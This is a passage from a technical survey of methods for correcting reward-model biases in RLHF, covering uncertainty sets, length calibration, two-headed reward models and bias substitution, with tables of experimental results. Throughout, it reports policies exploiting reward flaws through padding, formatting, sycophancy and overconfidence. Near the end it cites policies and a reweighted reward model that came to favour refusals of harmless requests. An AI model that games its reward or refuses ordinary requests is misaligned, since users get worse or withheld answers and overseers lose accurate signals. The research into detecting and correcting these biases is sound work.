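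Limiting $d^\top\Sigma d$ amounts to penalizing the policy for the worst error in an ellipsoid that is wide in the directions where the scores are uncertain. Because this penalty replaces the usual one on movement, it changes the direction of the policy's move as well as shortening it.

In simulations with 100 possible responses and a uniform reference policy, the covariance update made the policy worse 6.7% of the time, compared with 19.0% for an update that ignored the errors. Subtracting a tenth of the variance from each score gave 19.8%, and subtracting the full variance gave 33.0%. The theorem covers only policy changes small enough that no response's probability reaches zero. Far outside that range, the covariance update was the riskier update in one of 20 simulated problems.

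The exact update is impractical for whole texts, so the language-model version divides the centred scores by their variance and keeps the ordinary KL constraint. Banerjee and colleagues estimated the variances from 20 reward models and used a separate reward model, trained on human preferences, as the true reward. The table shows the probability that the trained policy did worse than the reference.

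| Policy and size of the allowed move | Ordinary training | Variance penalty | Scores divided by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (1.4B), 1 | 16.2% | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| Pythia (1.4B), 8 | 37.8% | 37.2% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B), 1 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B), 8 | 64.3% | 62.3% | 4.7% |

The gains for Qwen are large, but the measure counts how often a policy gets worse, so a high score can come with small improvements. The evaluator might also share a bias toward length or lists with the 20 reward models, in which case exploiting that bias would count as an improvement.

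These experiments used only the diagonal of $\Sigma$. A length bias raises the scores of all long responses together, so it belongs in the off-diagonal entries. An auditor could add it by hand. If $\ell(y)$ is a response's length relative to the average for the prompt, $\tau^2$ the variance of the bias per unit of length, and $s^2$ the remaining noise, the covariance is

$$\Sigma(y,y')=\tau^2\,\ell(y)\,\ell(y')+s^2\,\mathbf 1[y=y']$$

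The theory allows such a matrix, but Banerjee and colleagues did not test one. The model also assumes that errors average to zero, so the auditor should first subtract the average bias and use $\tau^2$ only for the remaining uncertainty. For example, if matched pairs show a bonus of $1\pm0.3$ points, the auditor subtracts 1 and sets $\tau$ to 0.3.

A variance term captures the bias toward agreeing with the user better than a fixed correction does. The bonus for agreeing with a false belief is positive on some prompts and negative on others, so its variance is large and its average is a poor guide to the error on any one prompt. Assigning agreement a large variance would discourage the policy from changing how often it agrees, on any prompt. That limits sycophancy, but it also slows learning on prompts where the user is right. The only protection against a bias missing from the matrix is $s^2$,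 which treats all responses alike.

### Known features with unknown weights

Sometimes a developer knows which features the true reward depends on but not how much each one matters. In their work on correlated proxies, Liu and colleagues build this knowledge into their max-min problem over all rewards with correlation $\rho$ to the proxy. The linear version allows only rewards that have this correlation and are weighted sums of listed features, $r=\theta\cdot\phi$, with every weight zero or positive.

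To see what the list changes, rescale the features so that under the reference policy they are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. Let $v$ be the shift in their averages, and suppose that the proxy $\bar r$ is itself a weighted sum of them. Without the sign requirement, the worst-case gain is

$$\rho\,\mathbb E_\pi[\bar r]-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\lVert v\rVert^2-\mathbb E_\pi[\bar r]^2}$$

The general version uses the chi-square divergence in place of $\lVert v\rVert^2$, which is never larger than the divergence. With $\lVert v\rVert^2$, a policy is penalized only for changing listed features. If bullet points are not on the list, the policy can add them without penalty, which is dangerous only if readers care about them.

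The sign requirement can make the method's recommendation worse. In the earlier toy case, the true reward is correctness and the proxy adds half of length, giving a correlation of 0.89. Only two weightings of correctness and length have that correlation: (1, 0), which is the true reward, and (0.6, 0.8). The worst-case gains are 0.6 for more correctness and 0 for more length, the same as in the general version. If the developer underestimates the correlation as 0.7, the possible weightings are (0.31, 0.95) and (0.95, −0.33). The sign requirement excludes the second because its weight on length is negative, so the method recommends padding, with a supposedly guaranteed gain of 0.95 per unit. With more features, the set is less sensitive to such errors, but it still excludes the true reward whenever padding makes answers worse.

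Liu and colleagues tested both versions against the chi-square penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues in five environments. All policies trained on the proxy reward alone. The table shows the true reward, in thousands for glucose.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Reference policy | Chi-square penalty | General max-min | Linear max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Speed replaces commuting time | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −675 |
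| Pandemic | Leaves out political cost | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −9.9 |
| Glucose | Cost of care replaces health risk | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | Not run |
| Tomato watering | Large bonus for standing at a sprinkler | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | Not run |
| Chat | Small reward model replaces a large one | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | Not run |

The chi-square penalty achieved the highest true reward in three of the five environments. The comparison favours it somewhat, because its recommended settings were tuned on true reward, while Liu and colleagues chose their correlation by worst-case reward. In the chat environment, the average of five reward models reached 16.12, lower than either robust method.

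The max-min versions score much better on worst-case reward, the quantity they optimize. In traffic, the general version scored −268, compared with −19,600 for the chi-square penalty. But every reward in the set gives the reference policy an average reward of exactly zero, so keeping the reference policy would have scored higher than either. The same is true in the other environments. Training did not come close to solving the max-min problem, so these results are weak evidence about how well its exact solution would work.

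The linear version achieved positive worst-case rewards of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic, measured over weighted sums of the proxy's features. These fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when Liu and colleagues measured them over the features of the true reward, which include commuting time and political cost. The general version's worst-case rewards stayed at −0.06 and −1.11. The linear version's guarantee therefore did not hold in either environment when its list of features was incomplete, although in the pandemic it still had the better worst case and the highest true reward.

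Performance depends heavily on the assumed correlation. In the pandemic environment, the general version reached −11.0 at $\rho=0.7$ and −19.3 at $\rho=0.3$, well below the reference policy. In theory, setting $\rho$ too low only makes the policy more cautious, so the loss probably comes from errors in training or in estimating the divergence. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating $\rho$ from a sample with known true rewards and using the lower end of its confidence interval. For example, a correlation of 0.7 in a sample of 100 independent responses has a 95% interval from 0.58 to 0.79. For a reward model, the sample must compare responses to the same prompt, and its labels must not come from annotators who share the reward model's biases.

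The worst-case weights could also hint at which features a policy is exploiting, but they are weak evidence because the feature with the largest weight can change. In the traffic environment, it was acceleration during training but the distance between cars in the final evaluation.

Nobody has yet tried the linear version on a language-model reward model. The chat environment had only one feature, the score itself. A natural extension would use length, formatting, agreement and a measure of content as features. This would work fairly well for length, because the set can include reward functions with either positive or zero weight on it. Measuring content is the hard part, but without such a measure the set contains no reward function that rewards correctness itself.

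### Unlimited uncertainty along one feature

A developer who has no trust at all in the reward model's treatment of length can allow the weight on it to take any value. Any change in average length then has an infinitely bad worst case, so the policy has to keep average length constant. In the linear model, let $b$ be the length direction and $S$ the covariance of the features under the reference policy. For small moves, the problem is to maximize $\hat w\cdot v-\tfrac12v^\top S^{-1}v$ subject to $b\cdot v=0$, and its solution is

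$$v=S(\hat w-\lambda b),\qquad \lambda=\frac{b^\top S\,\hat w}{b^\top S\,b}$$

The number $\lambda$ is the covariance of score and length divided by the variance of length, so it is the slope of the line that best predicts score from length. Unlimited uncertainty about length therefore has the same effect as subtracting this line from the scores and optimizing as usual.

This differs from setting the weight on length to zero, as null-space projection does with a clean length direction. Suppose quality and length have a correlation of 0.6. The true weights on quality and length are (1, 0), and the proxy weights are (1, 0.5).

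| Treatment of length | Weights used | Change in quality and length | True gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.5) | (1.3, 1.1) | 0.375 |
| Delete the weight | (1, 0) | (1, 0.6) | 0.5 |
| Remove the correlation | (1, −0.6) | (0.64, 0) | 0.32 |

Removing the correlation does worse here than making no correction, because it prevents the policy from writing longer answers even when they are better. If quality and length were uncorrelated, both corrections would give (1, 0).

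Post-hoc length calibration is a simple way to remove the correlation between score and length. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) assume that a score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. They fit a smooth curve of score against length, using a local regression that gives more weight to responses of similar length, and subtract it. The method needs no training and can process 300,000 scored responses in 30 seconds on one processor. They also explicitly assume that the expected difference in true quality between two responses does not depend on their lengths.

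Across 33 reward models, the correction raised the average RewardBench score by 3.11 points, with changes for individual models ranging from −1.02 to +9.22. The average absolute correlation between length and score fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Huang and colleagues then used one of the reward models, FsfairX, to label preferences for training two language models. The win rates below are adjusted for length.

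| | Llama-3-8B, win rate | Llama-3-8B, characters | Gemma-2-9B, win rate | Gemma-2-9B, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.9% | 1,967 | 47.0% | 1,521 |
| Original scores | 41.8% | 2,404 | 62.8% | 2,365 |
| Calibrated scores | 51.4% | 1,867 | 69.5% | 1,798 |

Calibration kept Llama's average length close to its starting value, as the linear model predicts, but Gemma's answers still grew 18% longer. The curve also pools responses to different prompts, and Fein and colleagues found that a pooled correction can leave the correlation within prompts as large as before.

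In a later test, reported in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) found that length calibration, which assumes that length carries no information, turned FsfairX's bias toward elaborate answers into a bias against them. They used RM-Bench, a benchmark that separates pairs in which the better answer has the richer style from pairs in which it has the plainer one. Accuracy on the first group fell from 88.4% to 59.6%, while accuracy on the second rose from 49.8% to 80.1%. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 71.3%.

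*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) removes the correlation between reward and length during reward-model training. Its reward model has two output heads on the same network, trained so that their sum predicts human preferences. Additional loss terms train one head's score to correlate with length and the other's to be uncorrelated with it. Reinforcement learning then uses only the second head. At a given average length, policies trained this way won more comparisons than policies trained on an ordinary reward model, even after a much larger search over the ordinary model's settings, including length penalties and limits on the reward. A stronger KL penalty also kept answers short but lowered the win rate, as expected of a penalty that treats all directions alike.

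Both methods estimate the relationship between score and length before optimization. Chen and colleagues note that this relationship can change during reinforcement learning as the responses change, so a correction fitted to the initial responses may stop working. Any quality that correlates with length in the training data can also end up in the discarded head.

Shinoda and colleagues intervene inside the network. They find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They then fix each of these neurons at its median value for every response, so differences in its activity no longer affect the score. This changes less than 2% of the neurons. It is closer to deleting a weight than to removing a correlation, although it also freezes neurons that track both length and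 quality.

The effects on length were tiny. On RewardBench pairs where the better response was shorter, FsfairX's accuracy rose from 77.93% to 78.02%. On pairs where the better response had fewer paragraphs, it fell from 75.6% to 74.9%. Llama-3-8B trained on the corrected preferences won 51.2% of comparisons instead of 49.7%, but its answers were only 1% shorter. The method avoids the large reversal that length calibration causes mostly because it changes so little.

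None of these methods addresses unlisted features. Sycophancy is particularly hard to add to the list because, unlike counting exclamation marks, detecting it requires knowing whether the user is right, which a program cannot tell from the text alone.

### Errors defined by edits

Instead of naming a feature, a developer can collect pairs of responses that ought to receive the same score. Removing bold text from an answer is one such edit, and adding a sentence that repeats the previous one is another if a slight penalty for repetition doesn't matter. Each pair restricts the true reward:

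$$r^*(x,y')=r^*(x,y)$$

In the linear model, each independent edit determines the true weight along one direction, so the error in that direction is known and the uncertainty set can have zero width there. The set stays as wide as before in directions that no edit tests.

Developers can impose these restrictions by adding the pairs to the reward model's training data as ties. A tie usually counts as half a win for each response, so the loss is lowest when the scores are equal. But if other comparisons support a bias, adding ties reduces it without removing it. In the earlier example, annotators chose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, which produced a bonus of 0.41 points. If the developer adds an equal number of ties with the same difference in length, the longer answer wins 55% of the time overall and the bonus falls to 0.20. To bring it close to zero, the developer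 would have to add far more ties than there are original comparisons, or label the padded version as the loser.

Rare features may be much easier to correct. Zhang and colleagues created a strong preference for bold text with at most about 500 pairs. A few hundred ties might remove such a preference just as easily, but their experiment only tested creating one.

The evidence on retraining with constructed pairs is mixed. Huang and colleagues compared ten leading reward models. One of them, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM, was trained on pairs that language models wrote to counter six known biases. Its judgments changed least when the same chatbots gave deliberately brief or wordy answers, and it ranked 82% of the pairs in a length-bias test correctly, compared with 0% to 71% for the others. That test has only 17 examples and comes from the same researchers as the training pairs. Chen and colleagues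 report that earlier attempts to balance the data by length, or to add good answers to other prompts as rejected examples, either made the reward model less accurate or left its scores clearly correlated with length.

Liu and colleagues suggest using a more robustly trained reward model, such as one trained with a method called RRM, as the proxy in their max-min problem. Retraining would move the centre of the error set, and the max-min method would guard against the remaining errors. They did not test this combination.

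Both the edits and the feature lists depend on someone suspecting a bias, but adversarial search needs less foresight. A developer trains a second policy to find responses with high scores, has an independent judge pick out the bad ones, and adds these to the training data as rejected examples. Repeating this can expose strange preferences that no one would list, such as the bonus for "goblin", and responses unlike anything in the original data. But each round finds only errors that the judge can detect. If the judge also overrates padded answers, the search will miss them. If the judge flags only responses on which several reward models disagree, the search will miss the errors those models share. A search may also find nothing because it didn't try the responses that would reveal an error.

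An edit can also remove something useful. Turning a list into a paragraph may make instructions harder to follow, and labelling the two versions a tie would train the reward model to ignore a real difference. For such features, having people judge each pair is safer than applying a general rule.

### Combining measured biases with room for unknown ones

A set that is wide along the measured biases leaves other errors uncovered, while a ball large enough for the measured biases allows hardly any improvement. An obvious compromise is to add the two together. Let $b_k$ be the direction of the $k$th measured bias, $A_k$ the remaining uncertainty about its size, and $\varepsilon$ the radius of a small ball for everything else. The set contains all errors of the form $\sum_k a_kb_k+u$ with $|a_k|\le A_k$ and $\lVert u\rVert\le\varepsilon$, and its penalty is

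$$\sum_k A_k\,|b_k\cdot v|+\varepsilon\lVert v\rVert$$

This is a proposal. None of the works described here has tested it on a reward model.

In the two-feature example where padding makes answers worse, the true weights are (1, −0.5) and the proxy weights are (1, 0.5). Suppose an audit estimates the proxy's error on length as $1\pm0.3$. The developer subtracts 1 from the proxy's length weight, which gives corrected weights of (1, −0.5), and sets $A=0.3$ for length.

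| Set | Change in quality and length | True gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited uncertainty about length | (1, 0) | 0.50 |
| Corrected centre, ±0.3 along length | (1, −0.2) | 0.58 |
| The same with a ball of radius 0.1 | (0.90, −0.18) | 0.57 |
| *True weights known* | *(1, −0.5)* | *0.625* |

Measuring the size of the bias is worthwhile because it lets the policy shorten its answers instead of only keeping their length constant. Including the ball has little downside here and extends the guarantee to any further error of up to 0.1.

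The ball does not correct such an error, because it only reduces how far the policy moves from the reference policy. Its radius should reflect how much error the audit left unexplained. If a developer measures distance with the feature covariance under the reference policy, the ball acts like a slightly stronger KL penalty, and tuning that penalty may give the same protection.

### Which sets cover which failures

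| Failure | Sets that can cover it | Sets that do not | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Known features with unknown weights; covariance with a length term; unlimited uncertainty along length | Variances from an ensemble trained on the same labels | Longer answers are sometimes better, and removing the correlation removes that credit too |
| Format | Known features; ties between edited versions | A list that omits the format in question | Some formats help the reader |
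| Sycophancy | Covariance with an agreement term that can take either sign; pairs in which the user is known to be wrong | One fixed correction for agreement; methods limited to surface features | Agreement is correct when the user is right |
| Model style | A ball, at the cost of discounting everything else; possibly covariance estimated across different pretrained models | Lists of countable features | No one has isolated style from quality |
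| Unfamiliar responses | Chi-square penalty; adversarial search with an independent judge | Linear sets, if the listed features look normal | The search may miss the responses that the policy later finds |
| Noise | Covariance estimated from an ensemble, after removing shifts between prompts | Deleting a feature; ties that test only a few edits | The policy can learn errors that a trained reward model repeats |

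## Checking that a correction has not moved the error elsewhere

Suppose a developer finds that a reward model overrates long answers, removes the bonus for length, and confirms on a test set that the score no longer depends on length. A policy trained on the corrected score can still get worse, because it may exploit some other flawed feature more than before. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call this bias substitution in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Standard tests can miss it because they use a fixed collection of prompts and responses (the audit distribution), while the damage appears in the responses that the optimized policy produces (the policy-induced distribution).

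### A bias that returns after the audit

Let $\Phi$ be a list of a response's features and $\hat r$ its score, each measured relative to the average for its prompt. The linear reliance of the reward model on these features is

$$g=\big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\,\hat r]$$

These are the coefficients from an ordinary linear regression of score on features. If the score is exactly a weighted sum of the features, the regression returns the same weights on any set of responses. Real reward models are not linear in such features, so $g$ depends on which responses the averages cover.

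For example, suppose quality $q$ and length $\ell$, measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's averages, are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. The true reward is $q$, and the proxy is $q+0.5\,\ell+0.2\,\ell^2$. Each further unit of length adds about $0.5+0.4\,\ell$ points, so the bonus gets steeper as answers get longer. When the features are normally distributed, the linear reliance on length equals this slope at the average length, so the reliance is 0.5 for the reference policy's responses.

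After the developer subtracts $0.5\,\ell$, an audit on the reference policy's responses finds that the score's reliance on length is exactly zero. Optimizing the corrected score with $\beta=1$ raises the average length to 0.83, with 0.5 coming from the correlation with quality and the rest from the curved bonus. At the new average, the reliance on length is $0.4\times0.83=0.33$, so two thirds of the original bias has returned. An uncertainty set that allowed a remaining length error of ±0.3 would have been wide enough at the start of training but too narrow at the end.

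The choice of audit responses can even reverse the correction. Lamparth and colleagues simulated this with uncentred features, keeping the reward model and reference policy fixed. The estimated reliance on one feature was 1.0 in one audit set and −1.4 in another, whose responses averaged 1.5 standard deviations lower on that feature. Correcting with the first estimate lowered the true reward by 0.10, while using the second raised it by 0.14.

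### How removing one bonus strengthens another

Substitution can happen even when the score is linear and the audit measures every weight correctly. Consider two features, length and expressed confidence, neither of which affects the true reward. The proxy gives each a weight of 1. In the reference policy's responses they have a correlation of −0.5, because longer answers contain more qualifications. If the features are normally distributed with covariance $S$, optimization shifts their averages by $S\hat w/\beta$. With $\beta=1$ and unit variances:

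| | Weight on length | Weight on confidence | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original proxy | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Length bonus removed | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | +1.0 |

The weight on confidence stays the same, but the policy's gain in confidence doubles because the length bonus had favoured long, hedged answers, which partly offset the bonus for confidence.

An uncertainty set built around length alone has the same problem. If the set allows any weight on length but treats the weight on confidence as certain, the robust policy keeps length constant and raises confidence by 0.75. The worst-case gain over the set is 0.75 points, but the true gain is zero. Shaping a set around known biases thus introduces a risk that a norm ball matching the KL penalty avoids, because the norm ball reduces the size of the policy's change without altering its direction.

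### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policy optimized on the original proxy with the policy optimized on the corrected one, using the same $\beta$. They check how the true reward changes and whether the average of any other spurious feature changes. A feature is spurious if it gives no further information about the true reward once the other features are known.

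| Change in true reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

In a contaminated success, removing the first bias improves quality more than the second bias reduces it. A developer who looks only at overall quality would see an improvement and could easily miss the second bias.

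Overcorrection may occur because the correction is too large or because it removed a feature that indicated quality. Applying different fractions of the correction can distinguish these causes. If some fraction gives a better policy than no correction, the full correction was too large, but if none does, the feature probably contained useful information.

One weakness of this classification is that it counts changes in either direction. If removing a length bonus also made the policy less sycophantic, the result would be classified as a contaminated success, even though both changes are welcome. It is therefore useful to report the direction of each change as well as its size.

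### Why the audit alone cannot identify the outcome

Add quality to the previous example. The proxy gives length, confidence and quality a weight of 1 each, the true reward is quality alone, and the correction deletes the weight on length. Now suppose a developer might apply this corrected reward model to any of four reference policies. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated in all four, but their correlations with length differ:

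| Reference policy | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit uses one fixed set of responses. For each response, the developer can record the original score, the corrected score, the features and even the true reward. None of these depends on which reference policy the developer will later optimize, so any statistic computed from them, such as ranking accuracy or the correlation between score and length, is the same in all four cases, although the outcomes differ. The true reward measures how good the audited responses are, so knowing it doesn't reveal which features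 change together in the policy's responses.

This is the proof by Lamparth and colleagues with the sign of one correlation reversed so that confidence rises. Checking whether the policy's answers became shorter would not help either, because average length falls by exactly 1 in every row.

The theorem shows that an audit can fail completely, not that audits are usually uninformative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models, in which accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome of best-of-n selection and 0.61 with that of reinforcement learning. There is also an exception when the audited responses come from the reference policy, because a developer who knows $\beta$ can reweight them by $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$ to estimate what the optimized policy would do. This estimate becomes unreliable when the optimized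 policy favours responses that are rare in the sample.

Tests that depend only on rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as doubling $\beta$. Corrections often change the scale, and sometimes they increase it. In one example by Lamparth and colleagues, removing a feature with a weight of 0.5 increases the standard deviation of the scores by 26%, because that feature had been partly cancelling the others. The policy then moves further from the reference, as if the developer had also lowered $\beta$ by 21%.

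To identify the outcome, it is enough to also measure the change in true reward and the change in each spurious feature, using responses from the two optimized policies. Lamparth and colleagues also prove this, but it follows almost immediately from how they define the outcomes. The difficult part in practice is finding a trustworthy measure of true reward and a complete enough list of features.

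### A length penalty in reinforcement learning

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether penalizing length replaces one error with another by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO. The reward was Skywork-Llama-8B's score minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens (short pieces of text). They trained with four random seeds at each penalty, for 600 steps each.

They then measured accuracy on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, which require a free-form answer, and 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. On TriviaQA, the model also had to state the probability that its answer was right.

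| | Before training | Penalty 0 | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The largest penalty shortened answers by 17%, but it also lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 15 percentage points and made the policy slightly more confident. Stated confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty is responsible. Most effects of the smaller penalty were too small to distinguish from chance, and neither penalty had a significant effect on sycophancy.

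MMLU accuracy did not fall, so a developer who used it as the only measure of quality would have considered the penalty a success.

The evidence that the penalty did harm is stronger than the evidence that it did so by replacing one error with another. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points with no penalty and by 43 points with the largest penalty. Of the 19 extra points, 15 came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Fein and colleagues had found that reward models already score hedged answers lower, and Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty also discouraged hedging. This is plausible, but they did not check whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence after the penalty, or whether the policy refused more questions. The experiment also covers only one reward model, one policy and one training dataset, and accuracy under the largest penalty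 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%.

Which error optimization shifts to may depend on the reward model and the policy. Miao and colleagues, whose work Lamparth and colleagues discuss, used the same kind of length penalty with a different reward model and three other language models. Late in training, the policies gave overcautious refusals, which is nearly the opposite of overconfidence. But Miao and colleagues did not measure how often policies trained without the penalty refused.

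Retraining the reward model can also lead to new exploits. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a reward model retrained on pairs in which the rejected response showed at least one known exploit and the preferred response showed none. When a policy was optimized against the retrained model, an outside measure of quality again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Most of the exploits in this second run differed from those in the first. The paper proposes looking for exploits throughout training and adding penalties as they appear.

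*HARVE* (2026) gives a possible reason why correcting one bias is often not enough. It finds that exploitable features, including presentation patterns other than length, occupy several directions in a reward model's internal representation. Its method removes several of these directions from the final layer at once, which leaves the policy fewer flaws to exploit but does not protect against features outside the chosen directions.

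### Two published length corrections under selection

Lamparth and colleagues also retested Huang and colleagues' length calibration and Fein and colleagues' projection on five reward models. They used each reward model, before and after correction, to select the best of 64 responses to general instructions. The table shows the correlation between score and length among responses to the same prompt. It also shows the win rate, which is how often a judge preferred the corrected model's selection to the uncorrected model's, adjusted for length. A win rate of 50% means no change in quality.

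| Reward model | Correlation before | After calibration | After projection | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.17 | +0.05 | +0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.13 | −0.07 | +0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.07 | −0.14 | +0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.09 | −0.23 | +0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

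Although calibration nearly removed the pooled correlation with length, it reversed the correlation within prompts for all three Skywork models. On mathematics problems, the four newer reward models had almost no length correlation before calibration and positive correlations of 0.07 to 0.15 after it. Calibration also lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on these problems from 71.5% to 67.9%.

Even the correlation within prompts does not reliably predict win rate. Projection brought AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation almost to zero, but that model had the lowest win rate in the table. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the strongest remaining length bias after calibration, yet its win rate rose slightly. The experiment did not track other features, so the losses in win rate could come from overcorrection or from the error moving to another feature.

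The comparison is limited because Lamparth and Fein also developed the projection method, and they used the calibration at its default strength instead of tuning it for each reward model. The differences in win rate are small, and the adjustment for length is imperfect. In another study they cite, asking one model for answers of different lengths made its adjusted win rate vary from 23% to 29%.

### Length and sycophancy in eight language models

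Correcting for length is more likely to affect sycophancy if length and sycophancy are related in the policy's responses. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for differences between models and posts (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0).

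A penalty on length might therefore encourage endorsement, but the link depends on how one measures sycophancy. When the models gave a separate yes-or-no verdict on the poster, siding with the poster was not reliably associated with the length of the open-ended response. By contrast, Beigi and colleagues found that training a policy to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy increased the other as well. An earlier abstract of *Reward Bias Substitution* reported that the direction of the link reversed where human and model judges disagreed. A developer should measure the relationship in their own policy's responses rather than assume that shorter responses will be more or less sycophantic.

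### What published corrections report

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on reducing biases in preference learning, and none reports enough to establish a clean success:

- Five works show a fall in true reward in at least one setting. For two of them, the calibration and the projection, the evidence comes from the retests described above.
- Twelve others report better results after optimization but do not track a full list of other features. These include the two-headed ODIN reward model and the ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues.
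- The remaining thirteen do not isolate the effect of the correction on a policy's true reward. The max-min method of Liu and colleagues is one of these.

Many of the corrections may still have worked well. The survey applies a standard that did not exist when the researchers designed their experiments.

A correction can create a new fault in the reward model itself. When Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted training pairs to reduce a reward model's reliance on style, its accuracy on one group of safety prompts fell by 44 percentage points. They traced the drop to pairs in which a long, helpful answer was preferred to a short refusal. The reweighting had reduced the influence of these pairs, so the reward model came to favour refusals of harmless requests.

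### A checklist for corrections and uncertainty sets

The recommendations of Lamparth and colleagues apply to robust methods as well, with a few additions:

1. **List the features in advance.** Include at least length, expressed confidence and sycophancy. Formatting, hedging and refusals are also worth tracking.
2. **Use two reference policies from different model families.** The same correction can help one and harm the other.
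3. **Optimize with and without the correction.** Best-of-n selection is the cheaper test, while a short reinforcement learning run is closer to actual use. For a robust method, the comparison should be ordinary optimization at its best $\beta$.
4. **Measure correctness independently of the reward model.** Use known answers where possible, and include free-form questions.
5. **Report the change in every listed feature.** Give its direction and a confidence interval, and compare responses to the same prompt.
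6. **Report the spread of scores before and after the correction.** Otherwise, a change in scale can look like the effect of removing a bias.
7. **Try partial corrections if quality falls.** This shows whether a smaller correction would have worked.
8. **Estimate the correction on a second audit set.** For example, use one set with human labels and one with labels from a language model, and check whether both lead to the same outcome.
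9. **Repeat the measurements during training.** If the reliance on a feature has moved outside the range that the uncertainty set allows, re-estimate the set on the policy's current responses.

Tracking many features will produce some false alarms. With ten independent features and 95% intervals, there is a 40% chance that at least one appears to change when none has. Lamparth and colleagues accept this to miss fewer real changes, and a developer can repeat the test on new prompts before acting on a small change. Averages can also hide a change, as when the policy becomes overconfident on hard questions and more hesitant on easy ones. Passing all nine checks rules out substantial average shifts in the listed features for the policies tested, but the policy may still be exploiting an unlisted feature.
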